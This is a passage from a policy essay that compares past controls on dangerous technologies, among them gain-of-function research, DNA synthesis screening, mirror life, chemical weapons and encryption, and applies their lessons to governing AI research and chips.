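By then the argument had become far more political. Some people think the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory, possibly after scientists had altered it, and others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. The question remains unsettled, but it affected policy because NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit. Critics called this work gain-of-function research, while NIH officials maintained that it did not meet the government's definition of research needing special review. The two sides were partly using different definitions, since the 2014 pause, the 2017 framework and ordinary scientific usage each covered different research.

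In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy to bring the scattered rules together into what COGR, an association of research universities, described as a unified framework for federally funded research on dangerous agents and toxins. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than fourteen months.

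NIH used the order to pause 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese-language news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is surprising that it made up so much of a list of pandemic threats, though a strain that resisted every drug would be a more serious threat.

### The ban of July 2026

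The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. It bars federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes are:

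1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Since 2012 the government had used almost the same list of seven effects to pick out projects for extra oversight, but only for 15 named agents. The 2026 policy covers any agent, and a project that fits the definition loses its funding instead of getting extra oversight.

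Scientists must declare in writing whether a proposal might qualify. If it might, a local committee of at least five people helps them assess the risks, and an outside review body then advises the funding agency on whether the work falls under the ban. The body may also audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year. If a laboratory wrongly declared that five proposals did not qualify, and each had a 25% chance of an audit, auditors would have a 76% chance of examining at least one. If the body audited only 5% of declarations, that chance would fall to 23%.

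Scientists who break the rules, and their institutions, can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years. This gives universities a strong reason to police their own staff, and a reason to discourage even permitted research that comes close to breaking the rules.

Most of the oversight system depends on later steps. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, which is presumably why CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation would come in mid-November. The same policy gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until both the guidance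 and the review body are in place, so a missed deadline does not allow them to restart.

The ban has two large gaps. First, a laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore it, although officials "strongly encouraged" such laboratories to set up similar oversight and warned that not doing so might count against them later. Universities that do take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but stopping all of it would require an act of Congress. Second, the ban mostly excludes purely computational research, including designing new agents on a computer, though it applies once someone proposes to make the agent.

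Lipsitch, who has spent more than a decade asking for stricter rules, worries that this policy could prove too lax or too strict. The policy's opening rules out the worst research "in any circumstance", but a footnote asks people to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so reviewers could use the text to justify either a strict or a lenient decision. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes similar fears among other supporters of tighter regulation.

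Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy will frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather pay for safer laboratories and better training. The government answers that the policy does not forbid essential medical products, but scientists have to predict whether reviewers will agree that a project is essential, and many will reasonably choose a different project.

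Safer laboratories would reduce the risk of accidents but not of misuse. They would also leave open Lipsitch's main question, whether the few most dangerous experiments are worth doing even in a good laboratory. The microbiologists' case is strongest for the large amount of related but less dangerous work. A narrower ban with clearer examples would probably satisfy more people on both sides than this one does.

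### Screening orders for DNA

Another way to reduce the risk is to control something that dangerous work needs. Researchers often buy DNA made to order, and a supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who is buying. Interest in such screening grew after scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

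Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for staff and software, annoy some customers, and can be undercut on price by careless competitors. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval, and 36 of them sent DNA that proper checks should have stopped.

The Biden administration tried to strengthen the practice with OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which still relied heavily on suppliers vouching for themselves. In May 2025, Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. The revision came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

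Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, and screen every order above a minimum length with a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must keep their records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The rules also cover benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

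These requirements phase in and take full effect in October 2027. They are executive policy, so a later president can change them. They also do not bind private buyers or suppliers that serve only private buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would make screening mandatory for every company selling to American customers.

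Unusually, the industry is asking for the law. The heads of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), alongside the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that already screen want their competitors to bear the same cost, much as DuPont preferred a treaty that also bound its European rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the law may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty.

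Screening is much easier for scientists to comply with than the gain-of-function ban, because most of them only have to choose an approved supplier, not predict what an experiment will produce. Officials can also test screening by placing trial orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Nobody has proposed a comparable measure of success for gain-of-function policy.

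Screening DNA orders is an imperfect chokepoint, though. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports Gronvall's objection that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. The article also notes that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, apart from encouraging manufacturers to take them back. The bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its work in time. Gronvall supports screening but wants more spent on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against a natural pandemic. Screening also cannot prevent an accident in a laboratory that has permission to do the research.

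### Forgoing mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but all known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

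Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses that keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and keep multiplying in the wild. The group thought building one was at least a decade away. One of its leaders, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

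The scientists restrained themselves at the earliest possible point, and they looked further ahead than the organisers of Asilomar had. Forgoing mirror organisms also required little sacrifice. Chemists are interested in mirror molecules as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but they can make the molecules without making an organism. Very few careers depended on making one, and no company was selling anything that required it.

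Governments have begun to follow. Under the July 2026 policy, creating mirror organisms counts as making an agent more harmful, so federal grants cannot pay for it. But as 虎嗅网 reports, no government has banned the work by law, and scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense yet. Some of the tools that would help to build a mirror organism have other uses, and researchers will have to decide how close to building one they may go. The danger is also hard to check because testing it most directly would mean creating the hazard itself, the same problem that troubled Kourilsky at Asilomar.

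Mirror life is an encouraging case, but scientists have not yet had much temptation to break the agreement. The flu researchers had already completed experiments, held grants, and sincerely believed their work could save lives. They accepted a year's pause, but most of them would not give up the work.

### Why money was a weaker lever than in the 1970s

NIH had gotten most recombinant DNA researchers to follow its rules by threatening to withdraw their funding. With gain-of-function research, the same threat led to twelve years of pauses, exemptions and rewritten rules. Four differences between the two cases explain much of the contrast.

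| | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Few had high containment | By 2008, 1,362 American level 3 laboratories had registered to handle especially dangerous agents |
| Funders | In the United States, mainly NIH and the National Science Foundation | Several federal agencies, foundations, universities and foreign governments |
| What the rules cover | A technique | A result that someone has to predict |
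| Who reviews the work | An NIH committee that debated in public | Until 2026, NIH staff and a panel that met in private |

Most of those laboratories have never done a disputed experiment, but many more people could do one than in 1975, and the leaders of the field cannot know them all. Having more funders also makes it easier to do work that the rules don't cover. In 2022, scientists at Boston University reported work on an altered version of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials said they would have liked to discuss it first. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself and had not needed federal clearance.

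The definition probably caused the most trouble. The 1976 rule covered many harmless experiments, but biologists could tell whether it applied because they knew whether they were joining DNA from different species. A rule about making pathogens more dangerous addresses the right risk, but nobody knows for certain whether an experiment will do that until it is over. Scientists who expect a harmless result can therefore honestly declare that the rule does not apply. Some of these pathogens really are dangerous, and nobody has found evidence like the Falmouth meeting's conclusions about K-12 that would let most of the field relax.

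NIH was both funder and regulator in the 1970s too, so that conflict of interest alone does not explain the difference. But at that time outsiders could follow and challenge its decisions. The 2017 framework gave them no way to do so, which made suspicion hard to answer after COVID-19. The new review body must publish its recommendations every year, with sensitive material removed, and its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. However, the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision on each grant.

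## Which features went with success

Gain-of-function research and recombinant DNA differ in several ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered most. Adding the nuclear and CFC cases helps, so the table compares all four on seven features that people commonly credit with making a control work, and on the four tests of success. The entries are rough judgements, and several changed over time.

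| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear materials | CFCs | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Features** | | | | |
| Few actors | Yes, in 1975 | Few suppliers, dozens of interested governments | Few producers, vast numbers of users | No |
| Scarce, detectable input | No | Yes | Yes, the gas itself | Weak (DNA made to order) |
| Substitutes | Yes, weakened bacteria | Partly, an ally's protection | Likely, but not yet on sale | Disputed |
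| Visible or measurable harm | None | Yes, from 1945 | Yes, from 1985 | Only escapes of other germs |
| Funder or buyer with leverage | Yes, NIH | Partly, the United States | Yes, members' markets | Partly, one funder among several |
| Low commercial stakes | Yes, until about 1980 | No | Low for makers, high for users | Yes |
| Built-in way to revise the rules | From 1978 | Little | Yes | Little |
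| **Outcomes** | | | | |
| People complied | Almost all | Most, with serious exceptions | Almost all | Yes with the 2012 pause, hard to tell since |
| Harm stayed small | Yes | No use in war since 1945, but nine nuclear powers | Mostly | No confirmed pandemic, though the origin of COVID-19 is unsettled |
| The control was the reason | Probably not | Partly | Largely | Unknown |
| Benefits outweighed drawbacks | Disputed | Probably | Clearly | Disputed |

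Only the CFC treaty clearly passes all four tests. Biologists obeyed the recombinant DNA rules, but the rules probably averted little harm because the experiments posed little danger. Gain-of-function policy is hard to score because scientists and officials still disagree about what it should forbid.

### Three more cases

Governments first tried to control chemical weapons downstream. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let countries make and store it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study of attempts to restrain weapons since ancient times, concludes that fear of retaliation did more than the law to keep armies from using gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, both with little fear of retaliation in kind. In 1985 exporting countries formed the Australia Group, an informal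 club that restricts sales of the ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then banned making and keeping the weapons, and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, 14 countries declared 97 factories that had made such weapons, and had destroyed or converted all of the factories by the end of 2022. OPCW (2023) confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last declared weapon. NACWC, India's authority for the convention, puts the total destroyed at 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries.

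Encryption is the clearest failure. *Restricting dangerous research* credits the RSA algorithm, which academics published in 1978, with ending the US government's near-monopoly on the best civilian cryptography. The government classified encryption products as munitions, and for much of the 1990s it generally let companies export them only with short keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many, yet takes almost no extra effort to use, so foreigners could use the strong version without scarce materials or equipment. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book, which people could carry abroad and scan into a computer. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users,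 who may have worried officials most, got it anyway. American firms lost sales to foreign rivals. Engineers also built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2023.

Heritable human genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this feasible, and in 2015 scientists asked that nobody try it in people until there was agreement on how to do it safely and ethically. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other researchers had known about the work and not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Some leading scientists then called for a global moratorium, but others thought it unnecessary, and reports from the national academies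 and the World Health Organization recommended conditions and oversight instead. Vermeer contrasts this with recombinant DNA, where a small community argued about technical safety. Far more people had a stake in editing embryos, and they disagreed about the ethics as well as the risks.

### Few actors at the right step

With fewer actors, fewer people have to agree and inspectors have fewer places to watch. Recombinant DNA fits this pattern, and so do encryption and genome editing, where many people had the necessary skills. Chemical weapons are an exception, since the convention had 193 members at the end of 2023 even though any country with a chemical industry can make some kind of poison gas. Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* lists only four UN members outside the convention: Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. Szilard's attempt at secrecy is also an exception,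 because it failed even though only two groups were doing the decisive experiments.

A better predictor of success is the number of actors who perform the step that the rule controls. The CFC treaty, for example, had to bind only a few producers. Similarly, four companies had 80% of the synthetic DNA market when its makers first tried to police themselves, according to Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*.

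Treaties may also work better when fewer countries negotiate them. Poirier and Hoffman found signs of this in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, which combined the results of decades of research. They suspect that larger groups weaken the text to get everyone to agree. Scharre and Lamberth note that the American and Soviet missile treaties had very complicated rules but needed only two governments to accept them.

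### A material that officials can count

Officials can refuse to supply a scarce material that a product needs, and if they can detect the material, they can track it. Where determined people wanted the product, the success of controls closely matched whether there was such a material. Officials had something physical to count when they controlled nuclear technology and CFCs, and those controls have lasted for decades. Encryption controls had nothing comparable and collapsed soon after online commerce took off. Vermeer finds the same pattern, and thinks that controls on knowledge and software are often necessary but rarely enough. Recombinant DNA is an exception, because the rules worked even though scientists could easily get the bacteria and enzymes. However, hardly any scientists wanted to defy those rules.

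Controls can work on a detectable material even if it is not scarce. Thiodiglycol is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink, so governments cannot ration it the way they ration plutonium. Instead, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals and to let inspectors in. The OPCW, which carries out these inspections, stepped them up in 2023, according to the yearbook of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

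Declarations are reliable only if the government making them is honest. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, 42 undeclared aerial bombs came to light, and OPCW teams verified their destruction in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syrian forces had also dropped chlorine, which is too common to keep out of a government's hands. Finding hidden weapons also costs money, and Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

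Inspection can also reveal more than a government is willing to show. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector has to enter a working factory to find out which. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Governments could accept nuclear inspectors more easily because nuclear plants are usually separate from other industry and from the rest of the armed forces. Inputs are therefore more useful to control if inspectors can check them without learning many other secrets.

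### Substitutes

People resist a control less if they can keep most of what they wanted from the product. The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs but left people with refrigerators, and biologists could do most of their experiments in weakened bacteria. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers allowed armies to keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which Scharre and Lamberth think helped it succeed. An alliance can also substitute for a weapon, as it did for South Korea. Encryption controls, by contrast, left foreign customers with a deliberately weakened product, and many bought from someone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also names alternative technologies as one of three conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success, along with scientific consensus and help for poorer countries.

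Substitutes work best when people want what the product does for them more than the product itself. A substitute did not prevent He Jiankui's experiment. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV, although doctors could already help such men father uninfected children safely by separating the sperm from the infected fluid. The couples did not need edited embryos, but the substitute was no use to a scientist who wanted to be the first to edit one. Gain-of-function research has a milder version of this problem, because safer experiments can answer many of the public health questions but not always the one the scientist most wants to study.

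### Harm that people can see or measure

Visible harm gives people a reason to agree on a control. It isn't necessary, because biologists paused their work before anyone had been hurt, and governments signed the CFC treaty before scientists had proved what was causing the ozone hole. It also isn't always enough. The bombing of Hiroshima showed how terrible nuclear weapons were, but it also showed that they worked. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers have kept them because they are much more useful in war.

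Loke did find that scientists and companies were more likely to restrain themselves when events had made a risk seem plausible. In nanotechnology, where the danger remained abstract, attempts at self-governance failed. Visible harm therefore seems to make agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't determine whether the agreement lasts.

Measurement helps by showing whether a control is working. Air samples exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, and the Chinese government then acted. No instrument measures how much pandemic risk a set of flu experiments has added, which is one reason the argument about them has gone on for so long. Measuring harm is little use if the first serious accident would be a catastrophe, because until then regulators can measure only inputs and near misses.

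### Leverage and commercial stakes

A regulator has leverage when it controls something that people need and cannot easily get elsewhere. NIH could offer grants, the members of the CFC treaty could offer access to their markets, and the United States could offer military protection. Regulators lacked this leverage when Boston University paid for its own coronavirus experiments and when He Jiankui, according to Chinese investigators, raised his own money. North Korea also needed little that the United States was willing to withhold.

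Poirier and Hoffman provide the best broader evidence for this feature. Outside trade and finance, they found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was the only design choice that might make treaties more effective. Oversight and transparency had no measurable effect. This is surprising because nuclear and chemical controls depend on inspection. However, inspectors can only report a violation, as they did in North Korea, and cannot make other governments respond.

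Some penalties are also too weak to matter. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). That change followed the fall of Assad's government in a civil war, and the suspension seems unlikely to have contributed much to it.

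Low commercial stakes do not reliably predict success. Comparing recombinant DNA in 1975 with encryption in the 1990s suggests that they do, but the other cases do not fit. Gain-of-function research earns almost nobody any money, yet scientists have fought over it since 2011, while nuclear, CFC and chemical controls have lasted in industries worth billions.

Who bears the cost of a control seems to matter more than how much money is at stake. The leading CFC producers could expect to sell the replacements. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids weapons but lets companies keep selling chemicals for peaceful uses. But encryption controls made American companies sell a worse product than foreign rivals not bound by the same rules. A wealthy industry may accept a control that binds competitors equally and leaves companies something to sell.

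### Rules that can change

People who write rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters on the ground, a method the ban did not mention. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules made before a weapon exists are more likely to succeed if they forbid a purpose, such as permanently blinding people, than if they depend on technical details. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and its members can update the lists that guide inspections. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which attackers had used in England the year before.

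The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample, because its members have never amended its text. They have separately added stronger inspections, but countries can refuse them. American officials relaxed the encryption rules several times, but the rules still failed because commerce changed faster than they did. So having a way to revise the rules doesn't reliably distinguish controls that people obey from controls they don't. Revision helps more with the other tests of success. It let biologists drop precautions they didn't need, and it made the CFC treaty strict enough for the ozone layer to recover.

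Treaty writers have thought much less about how to end a control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer, among others, and finds that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mainly cover what happens if one country wants to leave. A ban on superintelligence that lapses once scientists know how to build it safely would need a kind of clause that none of those treaties contains.

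### What earlier comparisons found

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and partly because they differ so much from one another. He concludes that controls need lasting agreement on norms, that physical things are easier to govern than knowledge or software, and that governments have to work with the private sector. These conclusions are sensible, but he judges failure inconsistently. He counts one scientist's defiance as a failure of genome-editing governance, yet credits nuclear controls with "unequivocal successes" despite much more dangerous breaches.

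Loke studied only *self-governance*, in which scientists or companies coordinate to reduce a danger with little help from government. Loke collected 20 possible cases from searches, earlier books and colleagues, then spent an hour or two on each. Loke scored cases higher when private actors led, the danger fell on other people, and the issue involved a technology. Seven seemed similar enough to AI development, but Loke dropped one for lack of information.

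In the remaining six, self-governance seemed more likely when:

- people found the risk plausible;
- the government might step in if nobody else acted;
- the field was small;
- gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported it;
- eminent scientists supported it.

Pharmaceutical companies pressed their DNA suppliers to screen orders. Governments usually wrote their own rules afterwards, though the official guidance on DNA screening was weaker than both industry standards. Issues in Science and Technology, which looks at nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors, is more categorical: "Self-policing by technical experts is never enough".

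Loke warns that the cases are few, that many come from biotechnology, and that the findings may not apply elsewhere. The scoring is also uncertain. Loke rates Szilard's campaign and Asilomar as the two most successful efforts, but Hatz reports that Grace, who studied Szilard in much more detail, thought his success was limited or ambiguous at best.

### How much a few cases can show

If someone labels four cases as successes or failures, then scores them on seven irrelevant features by tossing a coin, there is about a 36% chance that at least one feature will match the outcomes perfectly. With seven cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Even that figure understates the risk of a spurious match, because people usually choose the features after they know how the cases turned out.

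The features also tend to occur together. A young field is often small, has one main funder and earns little money, and recombinant DNA research had all of these advantages. Another possible explanation is that people had little need for what was banned, so a control may look well designed when it worked mainly because it required only a modest sacrifice. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether countries will give it up. Most armies could do without gas because they had other ways of killing, and most biologists could do without the few experiments that the Guidelines banned.

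Famous cases get too much attention as well. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. The evidence on inspection also comes mostly from nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, but only two other major arms agreements that required it, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

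Poirier and Hoffman tried to avoid this bias by collecting every study that measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries, and they found 224. Treaties on trade and finance generally worked, but those on the environment, security and human rights had no measurable effect overall. The Montreal Protocol is therefore an unusual environmental treaty, and people cite it so often because it succeeded. The collections by Maas and AI Impacts have a similar problem.

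Governments' choice of which controls to try also biases the record. Röhrlich observes that they adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. We can therefore learn little from the record about how well a much stricter system, such as the one Acheson and Lilienthal proposed, would have worked.

Recombinant DNA is the hardest case to use in these comparisons, because if the danger was imaginary, almost any precaution would have seemed to work. Without it, the successes are nuclear materials, CFCs and chemical weapons. All three involved a physical material that officials could count and a harm that people had already seen, while encryption, genome editing and gain-of-function research largely lacked both. It is therefore impossible to tell from the remaining cases which feature mattered more. None of them is a clear success that came before the harm,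 which is what people who want to act early on AI hope for.

### What the surviving features change

Five features still look useful, some in a narrower form: few actors at the controlled step, a countable material, acceptable substitutes, a penalty that people cannot easily avoid, and a way to revise the rules. Measurable harm also helps, but only if the harm starts small. In the decision rule, acting early is better when:

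$$K_E < p\,[(a_E - a_L)H + K_L]$$

A control averts a larger share of harm when there are few actors, a countable material and a real penalty. These features raise $a_E$ if they exist early, and $a_L$ if they last until the late control begins. A material that will soon become cheap and common is therefore a reason to act early. If it will stay scarce, as the capacity to make CFCs did, waiting is less dangerous.

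Substitutes mainly reduce the costs, $K_E$ and $K_L$. They often improve with time, and when they do, they reduce $K_L$ more than $K_E$, which favours waiting. Measurable harm also favours waiting, because it gives people a better estimate of $p$ and, if it appears while the damage is still small, raises $a_L$.

Being able to revise the rules reduces $K_E$, because people can drop an early control if the danger turns out to be imaginary. In the earlier invented example with the strong late control, waiting was better because the early control cost 10 and the right-hand side was only 6. Suppose now that the cost of 10 is spread evenly over thirty years, and that scientists learn after five years whether the danger is real. There is a 5% chance that it is real and the control stays in place, at the full cost of 10, and a 95% chance that it is not and the control is dropped, at a cost of about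 1.7. The expected cost is then about 2.1, which is less than 6, so acting early is better even though the danger is no more likely than before.

The calculation assumes that people will lift the control promptly once they know it is unnecessary, but NIH did not do so after the Falmouth meeting.

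## AI before release: research, chips and training

Governments and companies can try to control an AI model before the public can use it, when researchers find new methods, when a developer gathers *compute* (chips and the processing time they provide), when engineers train the model, and when they start using it in-house. The features that helped earlier controls are spread unevenly across these stages, as these rough judgements for the end of 2026 show.

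| | Research | Chips | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors at the controlled step | A few leading companies, with rivals close behind | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models |
| A countable material | No | Yes | Chips and electricity only |
| Acceptable substitutes | Depends on the topic | Slower or rented chips | Smaller or more closely confined models |
| A penalty people cannot easily avoid | Weak outside the United States | Strong while nobody else can make the chips | Weak if the company never releases the model |
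| Rules that can change | Yes, informal requests | Yes, executive rules | Mostly unwritten so far |

### Research that several companies do at once

AI research has no equivalent of plutonium. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for controlling chips, says that algorithms, data and skilled people are harder to detect and count than hardware. Governments in free countries also have few acceptable ways to tell scientists what to work on.

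AI now speeds up discovery, so keeping a discovery secret is useful for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had examined for two years. One researcher and an AI model found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. No system in use depended on HAWK.

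AI research is speeding up too. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assessed how much AI had accelerated the work at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that if its findings are right, AI is already helping far more than he had expected. He thinks the key question is whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips as AI improves AI. If it could, a government that controlled the chips would not control the pace of progress.

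In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, asked for a pause in one line of this research. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency.

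In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

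A Reuters story published two days later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that both companies and Google had paused, and that Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. The accounts are compatible, because the joint statement does not deny a pause, but outsiders cannot tell how much work has stopped.

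The request shared some advantages with the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium. Only a few companies were known to be doing the work, and they had reasons to cooperate. In *Locked Down*, a commentary on Washington's growing control of AI, Leicht suggests that developers comply with such requests partly because their own products alarm them and partly because they fear what officials would do if they refused.

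There was also a substitute in the newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A pause therefore needs to last only until people have switched to them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and the rest of the internet will surely take longer.

Two companies found such weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third could too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. On those figures, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the lead. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concludes from the Manhattan Project's leaks that developers should not put off AI safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would then be too close behind to leave much time for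 it.

The NSA was also considering stricter rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at important findings, and limit what customers can do with AI models. Some non-American cryptographers could then be forbidden to read their own work because it was classified. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

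Soghoian's objection is strong against permanent rules but weaker against a pause of a few months. The encryption controls of the 1990s tried to keep people from using methods that academics had already published, whereas here the companies have kept the methods to themselves. But a pause stops some of the best-equipped researchers from looking for flaws in cryptography just as everyone is being told to replace the old systems. A pause makes most sense if it is short and covers attacks on those systems but not tests of their replacements.

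### Why people compare chips with uranium

Sastry and colleagues base their argument for controlling compute on four properties.

- *Detectable.* Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, existed that year.
- *Excludable.* Whoever holds a chip can cut off anyone else who is using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another.
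- *Countable.* Officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs.
- *Made by few suppliers.* One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A rough calculation shows why size gives developers away. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above $10^{26}$ operations, a rule that no longer applies. An H100, a leading chip of that time, could perform about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that developers achieve about 30% of that in practice. The time needed is then:

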